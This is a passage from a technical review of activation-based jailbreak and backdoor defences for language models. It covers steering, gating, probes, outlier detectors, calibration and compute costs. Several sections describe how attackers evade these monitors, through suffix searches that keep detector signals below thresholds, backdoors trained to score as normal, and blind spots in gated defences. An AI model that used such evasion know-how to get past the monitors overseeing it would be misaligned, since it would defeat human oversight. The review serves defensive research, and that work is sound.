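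The comparison uses a safety direction that points from harmful prompts to their safe variants. It measures the gap between the prompt's score on this direction and the variants' average score, the gap between its cosine similarity with the direction and theirs, and the spread of the whole set of activations. If the prompt scores −1 and the variants score 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2, the first gap is 2. An outlier detector, which Lin and colleagues fitted mostly to measurements from safe variants, then checks whether the three values are unusual.

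If the gate stays closed, the model answers as usual. If it opens, the system either leads the model to refuse or tries to recover a helpful answer to a borderline request. The edits include a shift along the safety direction and, in some cases, a move part of the way towards the variants' average activation. For example, moving 28% of the way from (−1, 3) to an average of (1, 1) gives (−0.44, 2.44). When an attack runs over several turns, the system can also rewrite the next turn as text.

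Lin and colleagues tested versions of the system on 2,416 attacks and 2,925 harmless prompts, using Llama 3 8B:

| Version | Attacks not blocked | Harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 41.56% | 30.26% |
| Full NeuroArmor | 1.57% | 22.05% |
| Full edit without the gate | 0% | 100% |
| Gate without safe variants | 30.32% | 34.33% |
| Gate using only the gap in scores | 6.02% | 50.76% |
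| Simple shift instead of the full edit | 23.48% | 35.29% |

Without the gate, the edit blocked every prompt, harmless or not, so the system's usefulness on harmless prompts depends entirely on the gate. Removing the safe variants eliminated most of the benefit.

An unblocked attack does not necessarily produce a harmful reply. A judge model rated 25.66% of the undefended model's replies to attacks as harmful, compared with 0.87% of NeuroArmor's. Attacks that unfold over several turns were harder to stop. On a separate set of 600 such attacks, NeuroArmor reduced the unblocked share from 83.67% to 13.83%.

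NeuroArmor's results do not come from comparing activations alone. It stores safe variants for topics it has met before, but only 18% of the test prompts matched a stored entry exactly. For the rest, it chose between two sets of templates by looking for words such as "hack", "bomb" and "payload". The gate also uses rules that look for signs of jailbreak wording and multi-turn escalation. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their tests do not fully separate the effect of comparing activations from those of the templates and thresholds.

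### Skipping layers

A defence can also edit activations by skipping a layer, which means passing the activation on without the change the layer would have added. Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) do this in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, with a method called layer-aware mitigation. They compress the activations with a tensor decomposition, a relative of PCA for data with three or more dimensions, then train a classifier for each layer on labelled jailbreaks and harmless prompts. Each classifier estimates the probability that a new prompt is a jailbreak, and the system skips every layer where the estimate exceeds 0.7.

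The layer-skipping defence was tested on a version of Llama 3.1 8B with its refusals removed, so that the model's own safety training could not account for the results. Skipping layers stopped 78 of 100 jailbreaks, and the model still answered 94 of 100 harmless prompts properly. Most of the 22 jailbreaks that still worked contained an instruction to adopt a persona, repeated throughout the prompt. Skipping only the attention part of the chosen layers did worse, stopping 61 jailbreaks and leaving 92 harmless prompts with proper answers.

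The 78 includes replies that were truncated, repetitive or incoherent. These replies don't help an attacker, but they aren't refusals either. They suggest that skipping layers may work partly by breaking the model. Kadali and Papalexakis also caution that a layer where jailbreaks are easy to recognise may not be the layer that causes the harmful answer. Their test set had no optimised suffixes, and their results don't show how much protection the method would add to a model that still refuses.

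### Damage to ordinary answers

Researchers often check for side effects with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. JBShield changed the scores by less than 2%, and NeuroArmor did not change them at all. These results are weak evidence of how the edits affect a harmless answer, because a gate is unlikely to open for an exam question. NeuroArmor's gate never opened on MMLU or on the mathematics and programming tests that Lin and colleagues also used, so they interpret the result cautiously.

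The same kind of test is more informative for Jailbreak Antidote, because it edits activations on every prompt. Llama 3 8B scored 67.4 on MMLU with the defence and 66.7 without it, and a test of common sense also showed no loss. So a constant shift of suitable strength need not make a model less knowledgeable.

Higher strengths cause needless refusals. Shen and colleagues measured the share of replies to ordinary instructions that opened with a phrase such as "I cannot", and it rose with the strength. In one example, they asked for an anonymous letter celebrating a colleague's biracial marriage, and for information on how people used to write and send racist letters about such marriages. At a strength of 0.14, the model wrote the letter but also began to answer the harmful question. At 0.28, it wrote the letter and refused to answer the question. At 0.51, it refused both requests. The useful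 range was narrow in this case, and an operator would have to choose a strength without knowing which attacks will come.

Gated defences do most of their damage on harmless prompts that resemble attacks. NeuroArmor's false positive rate of 22.05% would be too high for ordinary traffic, but nearly half of the harmless test prompts came from a collection chosen to provoke needless refusals. NeuroArmor blocked 47.76% of the prompts in that collection and under 1% of the largest set of easier prompts. The undefended model blocked 65.35% of the prompts in the difficult collection, so NeuroArmor reduced needless refusals overall. In one small set of 250 prompts, however, NeuroArmor blocked 10 and the undefended model blocked 8.

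In a related test of JBShield, Zhang and colleagues replaced the harmful request in each of 850 role-play jailbreaks with a harmless one. JBShield still flagged about 81% of these prompts as jailbreaks on Mistral 7B and Vicuna 13B, but only 3% to 9% on the other three models. On Mistral and Vicuna, the toxic direction evidently responds to role-play wording as well as to harm, so JBShield would often edit the answers to harmless requests that use elaborate role-play.

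Layer-aware mitigation disrupted 6 of the 100 harmless prompts in its test. With so few prompts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 13%. Even at 2%, it would disrupt about 20,000 harmless requests in the earlier example of a million requests, only 100 of which are attacks.

### What a gate cannot catch

*Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (Mitra, 2026) derives a limit on many gated defences. If a gate reads the activations at one layer and prevents the edit whenever they lie in a region typical of harmless prompts, the defence will miss any attack whose activations lie in that region. The region might be a cone around a reference direction, a subspace, or the null space of a matrix like AlphaSteer's. The limit holds even if the gate checks every token of the reply as well as the prompt.

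This is true almost by definition. When the gate prevents the edit, the model runs exactly as it would without the defence, so any attack that works on the undefended model still works. In November 2026, Mitra withdrew the paper's experimental results because of errors in the evaluation code, but the argument does not depend on them.

The argument does not show that such attacks exist or are easy to find. A gate that reads every token at one layer, in the prompt and in the reply, reads everything the later layers use to compute each next token. If those activations exactly matched the activations of a harmless conversation, the answer would be harmless too. An attack therefore has to stay inside the region while differing enough from harmless conversations to produce a harmful answer. A loose region leaves plenty of room for this, but tightening it causes more false alarms. A gate that reads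 only the last token of the prompt is easier to evade, because later layers can still use harmful content in the activations of earlier tokens.

How easily an attack can evade a gate also depends on how the gate combines its signals. JBShield acts only if it detects both of its concepts, so an attacker needs to suppress only one of them. A gate that acted on a detection at any of several layers would be harder to evade, because it would miss only attacks that looked harmless at all of them.

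Lin and colleagues provide some evidence that attackers can find these gaps. They searched for suffixes that targeted the measurements NeuroArmor's gate relies on. These attacks got past the defence 15.60% of the time on Llama 3 8B and 21.80% on Gemma 2 9B, compared with 1.57% and 1.90% for ordinary attacks, which took no account of the gate. The defence's results against ordinary attacks were therefore a poor guide to its performance against targeted ones. Even so, the targeted attacks succeeded much less often than ordinary attacks did on the undefended models, where the rates were 41.56% and 53.52%.

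## How do defences flag an internal state as abnormal?

A detector flags abnormal activations, either to decide when to edit them or as a defence without any editing. The two main kinds are probes and outlier detectors. A probe is a small classifier that learns from labelled examples of attacks and harmless inputs. An outlier detector learns only what normal activations look like and flags any that are far from them. It could in principle catch a kind of attack that nobody has collected examples of yet, which a probe may miss, but the unusual inputs it flags are often harmless.

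### Learning from labelled attacks

Hidden-state forensics is a set of probes, although its designers' use of the word "abnormal" suggests an outlier detector. In *Exposing the Ghost in the Transformer*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran 400 ordinary prompts and 400 jailbreaks through a model. They compared the two groups' average activations in every attention component and every multi-layer perceptron, and kept the components where the averages had the lowest cosine similarity. They then trained a small neural network to tell attacks from ordinary prompts, using those components' values at the last token of the prompt. A lighter version gives the network only the number of values in each component that are above a cut-off such as 0.2. In a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation, keeping half of the 64 components leaves 131,072 numbers, which the lighter version reduces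 to 32.

The team trained separate networks to detect jailbreaks, false answers and backdoors. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone plants in a model during training and later activates with a trigger phrase. Across four models, the lighter version averaged 97.4% accuracy on jailbreaks, 92.0% on backdoors and 82.7% on false answers. The full version usually did better, but it averaged only 68% on the common misconceptions in TruthfulQA, where guessing would give 50%.

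All the ordinary prompts in the jailbreak test came from one collection of instructions, which also supplied the ordinary prompts for training. On two collections of jailbreaks not used to train the probes, the full version flagged between 91% and 100% of the attacks, and the lighter version flagged only 71% in one case. This second test apparently added no new ordinary prompts, so a probe that flagged everything unlike that one collection of instructions would also have passed.

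### Measuring distance from normal

An outlier detector starts from the activations of harmless prompts. Suppose again that each activation has only two numbers. The harmless activations have a mean of (0, 0), a variance of 1 on the first axis and 9 on the second, and the two numbers do not vary together. Two new prompts have activations at (4, 0) and (0, 4), both 4 units from the mean. Harmless activations typically lie about 1 unit from the mean on the first axis and 3 on the second, so (0, 4) is fairly ordinary and (4, 0) is rare. A useful score therefore has to rate (4, 0) as more abnormal, even though the two are equally far from the mean.

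One such score is PCA reconstruction error. The designer finds the principal components of the harmless activations, as in the search for a harm direction, and keeps only the few with the most variance. For a new activation *h*, the detector rebuilds as much as it can from the kept components and measures what is missing:

rebuilt activation = *m* + sum over kept components of ((*h* − *m*) · *u*) *u*

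error = length of (*h* − rebuilt activation)

Here *m* is the harmless mean and *u* is a kept component. If the detector keeps only one component in the example, it keeps the second axis. It then rebuilds (4, 0) as (0, 0), an error of 4, and rebuilds (0, 4) exactly.

In an outlier detector, the top PCA components represent normal variation and the detector measures what they leave out, whereas in Jailbreak Antidote the top component is meant to represent harm. The detector doesn't measure distance along the components it keeps, so a prompt at (0, 40) would also have an error of 0, although no harmless prompt comes anywhere near it.

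Mahalanobis distance keeps every component and divides by the normal spread:

distance² = (*h* − *m*)ᵀ *C*⁻¹ (*h* − *m*)

where *C* is the covariance matrix of the harmless activations. When the numbers do not vary together, this means squaring each deviation from the mean, dividing it by that number's variance and adding up the results. For (4, 0) the distance is √(16 ÷ 1) = 4, and for (0, 4) it is √(16 ÷ 9) = 1.33. The prompt at (0, 40) now gets 13.3, so the detector would flag it.

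The inverse matrix also adjusts for numbers that normally rise and fall together. Suppose two layers each produce a score with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the scores have a correlation of 0.9. A prompt that scores 2 at both layers has a Mahalanobis distance of about 2.1. A prompt that scores 2 at one layer and −2 at the other has a distance of about 8.9, because harmless prompts almost never produce that combination, although either score alone would be unremarkable.

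The covariance matrix is hard to estimate for full activations. For an activation of 4,096 numbers, it has about 8.4 million distinct entries, which a few hundred prompts cannot determine. If there are fewer prompts than numbers in the activation, the estimated matrix has no inverse. Designers can use only the variances and ignore the correlations, reduce the activation to a few numbers first, or use Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, which blends the estimated matrix with a much simpler one so that the result has a stable inverse.

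Nearest-neighbour scoring stores the activations of many harmless prompts, finds the few closest to the new prompt's activations and uses their average distance as the score. It needs no covariance matrix, and it helps when harmless prompts form several groups. Suppose questions about programming cluster around (−5, 0) and questions about cooking around (5, 0), so that their overall mean is (0, 0), where no harmless prompt lies. Mahalanobis distance would give a prompt at (0, 0) a score of 0, the most normal possible, while nearest-neighbour scoring would give it about 5.

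The same search becomes a kind of probe when the stored examples include labelled attacks. *SALLIE* (Azov, Rivlin and Shtar, 2026) stores activations from about 45,000 harmless inputs and 20,000 malicious ones, including images as well as text. At each layer in a chosen range, it finds the most similar stored activations and computes the share that are malicious, then averages the shares across layers. If four of the five nearest neighbours are malicious at one layer, three at the next and five at the third, the score is 0.8. The threshold for text on Phi-3.5, one of the models tested, is 0.65, so SALLIE would flag this input. In that set-up, it uses PCA only to shorten each activation from 3,072 numbers to 512 before the search.

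These methods predate chatbots. *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) traces the use of Mahalanobis distance to Lee and colleagues, who combined scores from several layers of image classifiers to find unfamiliar or manipulated inputs. Backdoor researchers also used this distance in SPECTRE, which filtered poisoned examples out of training data. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pham and Sun, 2026) names SPECTRE as a forerunner of its own detector.

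The broadest comparison for language models is MAAD, a benchmark for detecting misaligned behaviour. Derya and Sunar report that Mahalanobis distance on hidden states was the benchmark's strongest baseline overall across seven kinds of failure. That is a reason to try it before more elaborate methods, but a ranking among baselines does not show how many attacks it would catch at a usable false positive rate.

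### Choosing what to measure

Several recent detectors convert activations into a short list of numbers that should stay stable for normal prompts, then look for outliers among the lists instead of scoring the activations directly.

Derya and Sunar built Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV) after defeating JBShield with JB-GCG, a suffix search that keeps JBShield's toxic signal below its threshold. RTV computes the refusal direction by difference of means, then measures the cosine similarity between that direction and the activations at the last five tokens of the prompt. It uses layers 18, 25 and 32 of Llama 3 8B, so each prompt gets a "fingerprint" of 15 numbers.

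RTV then compares the fingerprint with two groups, 100 harmless prompts and 100 plainly harmful ones. Each group has its own mean and covariance matrix, and the final score is the smaller of the two Mahalanobis distances. RTV flags prompts that resemble neither group, so it treats a plainly harmful request as normal and leaves it to the model's refusal training. Suppose one of the fingerprint's 15 numbers averages about 0.2 for harmless prompts and −0.2 for harmful ones, with a standard deviation of 0.05 in both groups. A jailbreak with a value of 0, midway between the groups, is 4 standard deviations from each mean.

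The JB-GCG prompts followed much the same pattern. At layer 18, their similarities to the refusal direction were close to zero, between the positive values of harmless prompts and the negative values of harmful ones. By layer 32, they had moved towards the harmful group. These signs are the reverse of what the paper's definition of the refusal direction implies, but this doesn't affect the Mahalanobis distance. Calibrating RTV required harmful prompts but no jailbreaks.

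Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting (LCF), a detector built by Min and colleagues, needs about 200 clean examples and no examples of attacks. It measures the vector that each layer adds to the residual stream at the prompt's last token. From each number in that vector, LCF subtracts the number's mean across the clean examples, then divides by its standard deviation. The layer's score is the length of the resulting vector, which is a Mahalanobis distance that ignores correlations. For a vector of 4,096 numbers, a normal prompt scores about 64, because each number contributes about 1 to the squared length and √4,096 = 64.

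LCF next converts each layer's score into standard deviations above or below that layer's own average. This gives one number per layer, and the models tested have 28 to 48 layers. LCF then combines these numbers into the final score using a second Mahalanobis distance, which, unlike the first, includes correlations between layers and uses shrinkage. The two-layer example above shows why the correlations matter. Min and colleagues tried 16 candidate signals on Llama 3 8B and chose changes between layers because they best separated backdoor triggers from clean inputs.

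Manifold trajectory kinetics (MTK) replaces distances with ranks. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, store the activations of 800 harmless and 800 harmful prompts. At every layer, they sort all 1,600 by distance from a new prompt and average the ranks of the ten nearest harmless ones. The average is 5.5 if those ten are the closest of all (ranks 1 to 10) and 15.5 if ten harmful prompts are closer (ranks 11 to 20).

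The list of these averages, one per layer, is the prompt's trajectory. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues expect harmless prompts to stay near other harmless prompts at every layer. A jailbreak contains a harmful request, so it tends to lie close to harmful prompts at some layers and then drift towards harmless ones as the model prepares to comply. MTK finds unusual trajectories with an isolation forest fitted only to harmless prompts. The forest repeatedly splits the data at random values and treats a trajectory as an outlier if only a few splits separate it from the rest.

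### Setting the threshold

An operator usually sets the threshold by scoring harmless prompts that were not used to fit the detector and choosing the value that gives the desired false positive rate. With 1,000 such prompts and a target rate of 5%, the threshold goes just above the 950th-lowest score, so the detector flags the remaining 50. In the two-number example, if harmless activations follow a normal distribution, 5% of them have a Mahalanobis distance above 2.45. A detector with that threshold flags (4, 0) and passes (0, 4).

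The prompts used to set the threshold have to be new because the examples used to fit a detector score as more normal than new prompts would. Each example pulls the mean towards itself and widens the measured spread in its own direction. A threshold based on these examples' scores is therefore too low and causes more false alarms than planned. RTV's threshold is set on the same 200 prompts used to estimate its means and covariance matrices, so its false positive rate in use may well exceed the 5% target.

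Min and colleagues set LCF's threshold by leaving out each of the 200 examples in turn, refitting the last stage of LCF on the other 199 and scoring the one left out. The threshold is the score that 10% of the examples exceed. The actual false positive rates were higher than 10%, averaging between 12.5% and 15.7% in the backdoor tests and ranging from 13% to 22% in the jailbreak tests and from 13% to 19% in the prompt injection tests.

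Min and colleagues attribute this to the small sample. But with 200 examples, chance would typically shift the rate by about 2 percentage points, and would lower it as often as raise it. The error always goes the same way, so a likelier cause is that the procedure leaves the example out of only the last stage, while the averages and spreads in the first stage still include it. Sample size matters more for stricter targets. A false positive rate of 0.1% amounts to only 0.2 examples in 200, so an operator would need thousands of examples to set the threshold.

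Even thousands of harmless calibration inputs may not be enough to keep false alarms rare if later traffic differs from them. Azov and colleagues chose SALLIE's settings using more than 15,000 harmless inputs and allowed at most 0.1% of them to trigger an alarm. On the test data, the version that reads Phi-3.5 flagged 0.5% of harmless texts and 11% of harmless images. The version that reads Gemma 3 flagged 6% of harmless texts and no harmless images.

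The threshold can also make a good score look useless. With one threshold for all models, SALLIE performed poorly on images with Phi-3.5, with an F1 score of 0.50. F1 combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × attacks caught ÷ (2 × attacks caught + false alarms + attacks missed)

Azov and colleagues raised the F1 score to 0.99 by changing only the threshold. On Gemma 4, which they had not used to choose any other setting, a new threshold raised the score from 0.68 to 0.98 for images and from 0.62 to 0.79 for text. The inputs were already in mostly the right order in these cases, so only the threshold needed to change. On SmolVLM2, the smallest model, no threshold kept false alarms on text below the limit.

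When the team chose every setting separately for each model, the best overall F1 score was 0.87, on Phi-3.5. Gemma 3 reached 0.84 and SmolVLM2 0.52. About 1,550 of the roughly 2,550 test inputs were attacks, so even a detector that flagged every input would have scored 0.76. GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.93 when asked to judge the inputs without seeing any activations.

### Attacks that look normal

If the prompt at (0, 4) is an attack, neither of the first two scores will detect it. Its reconstruction error is 0, the lowest possible. Its Mahalanobis distance is 1.33, and a threshold low enough to flag it would also flag about 41% of harmless prompts. More calibration data would not help, because the estimate of the normal range is already correct and the attack lies inside it.

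RTV's results vary between attacks in a way that fits this picture. Derya and Sunar tested it on 50 prompts from each of nine standard attacks and on 164 prompts from JB-GCG, at a nominal false positive rate of 5%:

| Attack | Caught by RTV | Caught by JBShield |
|---|---|---|
| Request encoded in Base64 | 100% | 97% |
| Request translated into Zulu | 100% | 99% |
| Request split into parts (DrAttack) | 100% | 97% |
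| Request hinted at through clues (Puzzler) | 100% | 99% |
| Template with a searched suffix (SAA) | 100% | 100% |
| Prompts collected from the internet (IJP) | 96% | 91% |
| Optimised suffix (GCG) | 88% | 98% |
| Readable prompts from an automated search (AutoDAN) | 72% | 97% |
| Prompts refined by another model (PAIR) | 58% | 77% |
| Suffix designed to evade JBShield (JB-GCG) | 100% | about 0% |

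Prompts in encodings or rare languages look unlike either of RTV's groups, and RTV caught all of them. PAIR's prompts read like ordinary requests, and their fingerprints lie close to those of harmless prompts. JBShield did better than RTV on PAIR's prompts, but it needs examples of each kind of attack and assumes the operator knows which kind to expect, whereas RTV used the same settings for every attack. RTV's perfect result on JB-GCG depends on the 5% rate. At 1%, it caught 133 of the 164 prompts (81%).

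LCF shows even more clearly that an outlier detector may respond to disguise rather than harm. Min and colleagues tested it on three kinds of jailbreak and on harmful requests with no disguise at all:

| Prompts flagged by LCF | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play templates (DAN) | 92% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Optimised suffixes (GCG) | 65.5% | 84.5% | 99% | 99% |
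| Softer role-play | 62% | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Undisguised harmful requests | 27% | 65% | 61% | 92% |

LCF's 27% detection rate for undisguised requests on Llama 3 is weak, because it also flagged 13% to 22% of harmless prompts. LLMScan learns from labelled attacks how skipping a layer or replacing a token changes the model's computation. It separated the same requests from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.986, compared with 0.647 for LCF, so the information needed to tell them apart was available. The gap was much smaller on Qwen 2.5 14B, at 0.981 against 0.937. An outlier detector treats every kind of deviation equally, so other variation may obscure a difference that a detector trained on labelled attacks can learn to find.

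Whether an attack looks normal also depends on the text around it. Min and colleagues hid instructions in e-mails and in questions about code. LCF flagged every hidden instruction written in plain language, in both settings and on all four models. It also flagged all the malicious code hidden in e-mails. When the same kind of code was in a question about code, LCF flagged only 43% of it on Llama 3, but 88% to 100% on the other models. In one missed case, the instruction to insert a dangerous command scored 3.65, lower than the original question's 4.24.

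Detection also depends on the model. Azov and colleagues turned 140 text prompt injections into images. SALLIE missed all of them when reading Gemma 3's activations and none when reading Phi-3.5's.

Backdoors raise a further difficulty because the operator calibrates the detector on a model that may already have one. Min and colleagues tested 56 combinations of model, trigger and planted behaviour. On Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 7B, fewer than 1% of triggered inputs got past LCF on average. The averages for Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 14B were 4.2% and 1.3%, but each excludes one model whose planted behaviour had spread to clean inputs. In those two models, triggered and clean activations nearly overlapped, and about 77% of triggered inputs got past LCF. Including them raises the averages to 9.4% and 6.8%, and an operator who did not know about the backdoor would have had no reason to exclude them.

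LCF does not seem to detect false answers. On TruthfulQA, its score separated questions that the models got wrong from those they got right with an AUROC between 0.475 and 0.580, which is close to chance. At many layers, the scores for wrong answers were more spread out than those for right ones, but both were centred on similar values.

An attacker who knows the detector can also try to bring an attack's score into the normal range. To test LCF against this, Min and colleagues trained backdoors into Llama 3 with a penalty for high scores. With a light penalty, LCF still caught every triggered input. With the strongest penalty they tried, it missed 76.5% of inputs with one type of trigger, and 16.5% and 4.0% with two others. With a moderate penalty, LCF missed between 0% and 15.5% of triggered inputs, while a version that read only one late layer missed between 35% and 98.5%.

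Zhang, Zhao and colleagues searched for suffixes that would evade MTK. They could not directly follow the gradient of a rank, which changes in jumps, so they tried to move the prompt's activations closer to the harmless references and further from the harmful ones. MTK still caught 76% of the resulting prompts on Llama 2 7B and 85% on Vicuna 7B. Some of the prompts it missed failed to jailbreak the model, so 17% of attempts succeeded on Llama 2 and 13% on Vicuna. Similar searches against four other detectors that read hidden states or gradients succeeded on average in 60% of attempts on Llama 2 and 88% on Vicuna. But the search against MTK used a substitute for the real score, and a closer substitute might succeed more often.

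For RTV, the reported success rate is lower still, at 7% of 100 prompts, and the search took 13 times as many steps as JB-GCG needed against JBShield. Derya and Sunar explain this by a conflict between the attacker's aims: suppressing refusal moves the fingerprint away from the harmless group. There is reason to doubt the figure, however. The search was supposed to reduce the distance *d* from the harmless group. To do this, it minimised a sum that included the term

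*λ* ÷ (*d*² + *ε*)

where *λ* sets the weight of the term and *ε* is a tiny constant. This term gets smaller as *d* grows, so minimising it would drive the prompt away from the harmless group. In a pilot test, the smallest of five weights worked best, which is what one would expect if the term was hindering the attack. If the experiment used the formula as printed, RTV has not yet faced a proper test against an attacker who knows it. The search also ignored another way out. Since RTV treats plain harmful requests as normal, a jailbreak could evade it by imitating their fingerprint instead.

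### Harmless inputs that look abnormal

The prompt at (4, 0) may be harmless. If harmless activations follow a normal distribution, about 1 in 3,000 lies at a Mahalanobis distance of 4 or more. Even a threshold of 4 would therefore give a service with a million requests about 335 false alarms, compared with the 100 attacks in the earlier example. Real activations may produce extreme values more often than a normal distribution would, which would increase the number of false alarms.

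Most false alarms probably occur because harmless traffic differs from the calibration data. Min and colleagues found that calibrating LCF on general instructions did not work for e-mails or questions about code. For their prompt injection tests, they recalibrated it on 80 clean examples from the same setting. An operator would also have to recalibrate when users bring a new kind of task.

This also limits what the perfect scores on hidden instructions show. In the published examples, the hidden text began with a label announcing an instruction for the assistant, and the clean e-mails contained nothing similar. Longer insertions did not produce higher scores, so LCF was not simply responding to length. But the test included no harmless e-mails that contain instructions, such as a forwarded note telling a colleague what to do, and LCF may score those as equally unusual.

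Harmless prompts about sensitive subjects also commonly cause false alarms. For example, a user may ask about Harry Potter's criminal history, or a shopkeeper may ask which shoplifting methods to look out for. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues set several detectors to flag about 5% of ordinary prompts, then tested the detectors on a large collection of such questions. SelfDefend, which has a language model judge the text, caught 99% of GCG attacks but flagged 55% of the harmless questions. A probe on the last layer's hidden states flagged 32% of the harmless questions and caught only 38% of the attacks.

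MTK caught 95% of the attacks and flagged 2% of the harmless but alarming questions, compared with 5% of ordinary prompts. This is partly because a quarter of its harmless reference prompts were of the same alarming kind. To test whether the data alone explained the result, the team added similar prompts to the training data of seven other detectors. All seven then raised fewer false alarms on the alarming questions, with SelfDefend's rate falling from 55% to 26%, but six of them also caught fewer attacks. SaP, which draws a boundary around safe hidden states, flagged 1% of the questions instead of 3%, but caught only 41% of the attacks instead of 73%.

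## What access, data and computation do these defences need?

To use a detector or an edit, an operator needs access to the model's activations, suitable prompts to fit it on, and enough computation to run it on every request. Access is the strictest requirement, because more data or faster hardware cannot make up for a lack of it.

### Who can reach the activations

These defences need different levels of white-box access. A probe or an outlier detector only needs to copy activations while the model runs. An editing defence must also change activations before the next layer processes them. Some detectors compute gradients, which requires a backward pass that works through the layers in reverse, starting from the output. Circuit breakers require permanent changes to the weights.

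A model's developer can read and edit its activations and retrain its weights, and so can anyone who downloads an open-weight model and has the hardware for it. At two bytes each, the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model take up 16 GB, and reading or editing activations needs hardly any more memory. A standard set-up for retraining every weight uses about 16 bytes per weight, or 128 GB in total, because it also stores a gradient, a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages.

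Ordinary customers of a closed model cannot read or edit its activations, because they send prompts through an application programming interface (API) and receive only text. Five of the ten models that Xu and colleagues attacked, including o1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were available only in this way. They report defence results for only two models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, both with open weights. Some developers have let customers fine-tune closed models, but the customers only supply training examples and never receive weights or activations.

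The customer can still run a separate open-weight model on the same prompts and read its activations. Azov and colleagues suggest this use for SALLIE but did not test it. Xu and colleagues tested such a system, Hidden State Guard, which passes each prompt through an extra 7-billion-parameter model. It stopped at least 96% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded for 11 of 13 attack methods, but between 20% and 49% for the other two, a multi-turn attack and one that uses other languages.

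White-box defences rely partly on the fact that the protected model must understand a disguised request to answer it. A separate guard model is under no such constraint, and if it is too weak to decode a cipher, its activations may contain no trace of the hidden task.

### What data the methods need

The methods differ most in whether they need examples of attacks:

| Method | Harmless inputs | Harmful inputs |
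|---|---|---|
| LCF | About 200 | None |
| RTV | 100 | 100 undisguised requests |
| Refusal direction by difference of means | 128, plus more for choosing a candidate | 128 undisguised requests, plus more for choosing a candidate |
| Hidden-state forensics | 400 | 400 jailbreaks |
| JBShield | A calibration set | Undisguised requests and 30 examples of each kind of attack |
| NeuroArmor | 40 | 8,456 jailbreaks |
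| SALLIE | About 45,000 | About 20,000 attacks |

Harmless prompts are easy to collect, although they have to resemble the traffic the detector will process. Undisguised harmful requests are available in public collections. Examples of attacks are the hardest to obtain, because someone has to invent or discover each kind of attack first.

NeuroArmor's outlier detector learns mostly from safe variants, but building those variants also requires attack data. Lin and colleagues built them for 1,725 topics extracted from the 8,456 jailbreaks. The 2,416 attacks in their main test are another portion of the same collection, so NeuroArmor's 1.57% failure rate doesn't show how well it blocks kinds of attack that the collection lacks.

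A developer can also have a model write the examples. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, a 2025 Anthropic study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, used about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which were attempts to obtain information about building biological weapons. Claude models wrote the prompts from a document that set out permitted and restricted content, and the team varied them with ciphers, other languages and jailbreak templates. This method produces plenty of data, but the data covers only the ways of disguising a request that the team has thought of.

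### Fitting a defence to another model

An operator who switches models must recompute the direction, probe or outlier detector. Training usually starts from random weights, so the axes of one model's activation space have no fixed relation to those of another. In the four-point example, harmful and harmless prompts differ on the first axis. Another model could represent the same prompts equally well with the axes swapped, which would put the harmful prompts at (3, 1) and (−3, 1) and the harmless ones at (3, −1) and (−3, −1). A detector that still used the old direction, (1, 0), would do no better than chance.

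Activations often differ in length from one model to another. The three main models used to test SALLIE have 2,560, 3,072 and 2,048 numbers per activation, and 34, 32 and 24 layers, respectively. A probe built for one of them therefore cannot take an activation from another as input.

Some settings carry over from one model to another. For Gemma 4, Azov and colleagues reused the number of neighbours, the number of principal components and the relative range of layers they had chosen on other models. They still had to run every stored example through Gemma 4 and fit the principal components to its activations.

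This takes little computation. If SALLIE's 65,000 examples average 200 tokens each and the new model has 8 billion parameters, the run would take about 2 × 10¹⁷ operations, or some 35 minutes on a chip that sustains 100 trillion operations per second. Choosing a threshold and checking for false alarms on the operator's own traffic will probably take longer. A developer also has to repeat those checks after training the same model further, because training can change the activations.

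### Counting the operations

A model performs roughly two operations per weight for each token, one multiplication and one addition, so an 8-billion-parameter model needs about 16 billion operations per token. A linear probe multiplies the 4,096 numbers in an activation by 4,096 weights and adds up the products, which takes about 8,000 operations. Computing a full Mahalanobis distance requires multiplying the activation by a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, which takes about 34 million operations.

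The table compares these and other methods with the model's own work on one token:

| Computation | Operations | Share of the model's work on one token |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe at one layer | 8,000 | 0.00005% |
| Linear probes at all 32 layers | 260,000 | 0.002% |
| Removing a direction at all 32 layers | 520,000 | 0.003% |
| Full Mahalanobis distance at one layer | 34 million | 0.2% |
| Search through 65,000 stored activations at one layer | 530 million | 3% |
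| The same search after PCA to 512 numbers | 71 million | 0.4% |
| One extra forward pass | 16 billion | 100% |
| One extra forward and backward pass | 48 billion | 300% |

Many detectors score only the last token of the prompt, which further reduces their share of the computation. One full Mahalanobis score adds 0.002% to the computation needed to process a 100-token prompt.

The matrix for a full Mahalanobis distance has about 16.8 million entries and takes 67 MB at four bytes each. Storing one for each of 32 layers would take 2.1 GB, compared with 16 GB for the model's weights. RTV avoids needing such large matrices by reducing the activations to 15 numbers before computing a distance. AlphaSteer, the editing method that computes a different shift for each activation, also uses a matrix of this size. Its edit adds about 0.2% to the model's computation for each layer edited, and it has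 to repeat the multiplication for each token it edits.

The defences that need the most computation run the model more than once. An extra pass over the prompt takes as much computation as the first, so comparing a prompt with three variants of similar length takes four times the computation before the reply begins. Generating several complete replies takes even more, because the model has to process every token of every reply.

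### From operations to waiting time

The delay users notice does not rise in proportion to the number of operations. A model can process a prompt's tokens in parallel, but it generates a reply one token at a time. Extra passes over a short prompt may therefore add little to the total time, even if they multiply the computation needed for the prompt.

NeuroArmor compares each prompt with three safe variants. In Lin and colleagues' timing test, the undefended model took 41.3 seconds to generate its replies. With the defence, extracting the activations took 7.8 seconds and generating the replies took 41.6. The whole process took only 20% longer, even though the defence processes four prompts instead of one. The percentage would be higher for a service that gives short answers, since the time spent on the variants would stay the same.

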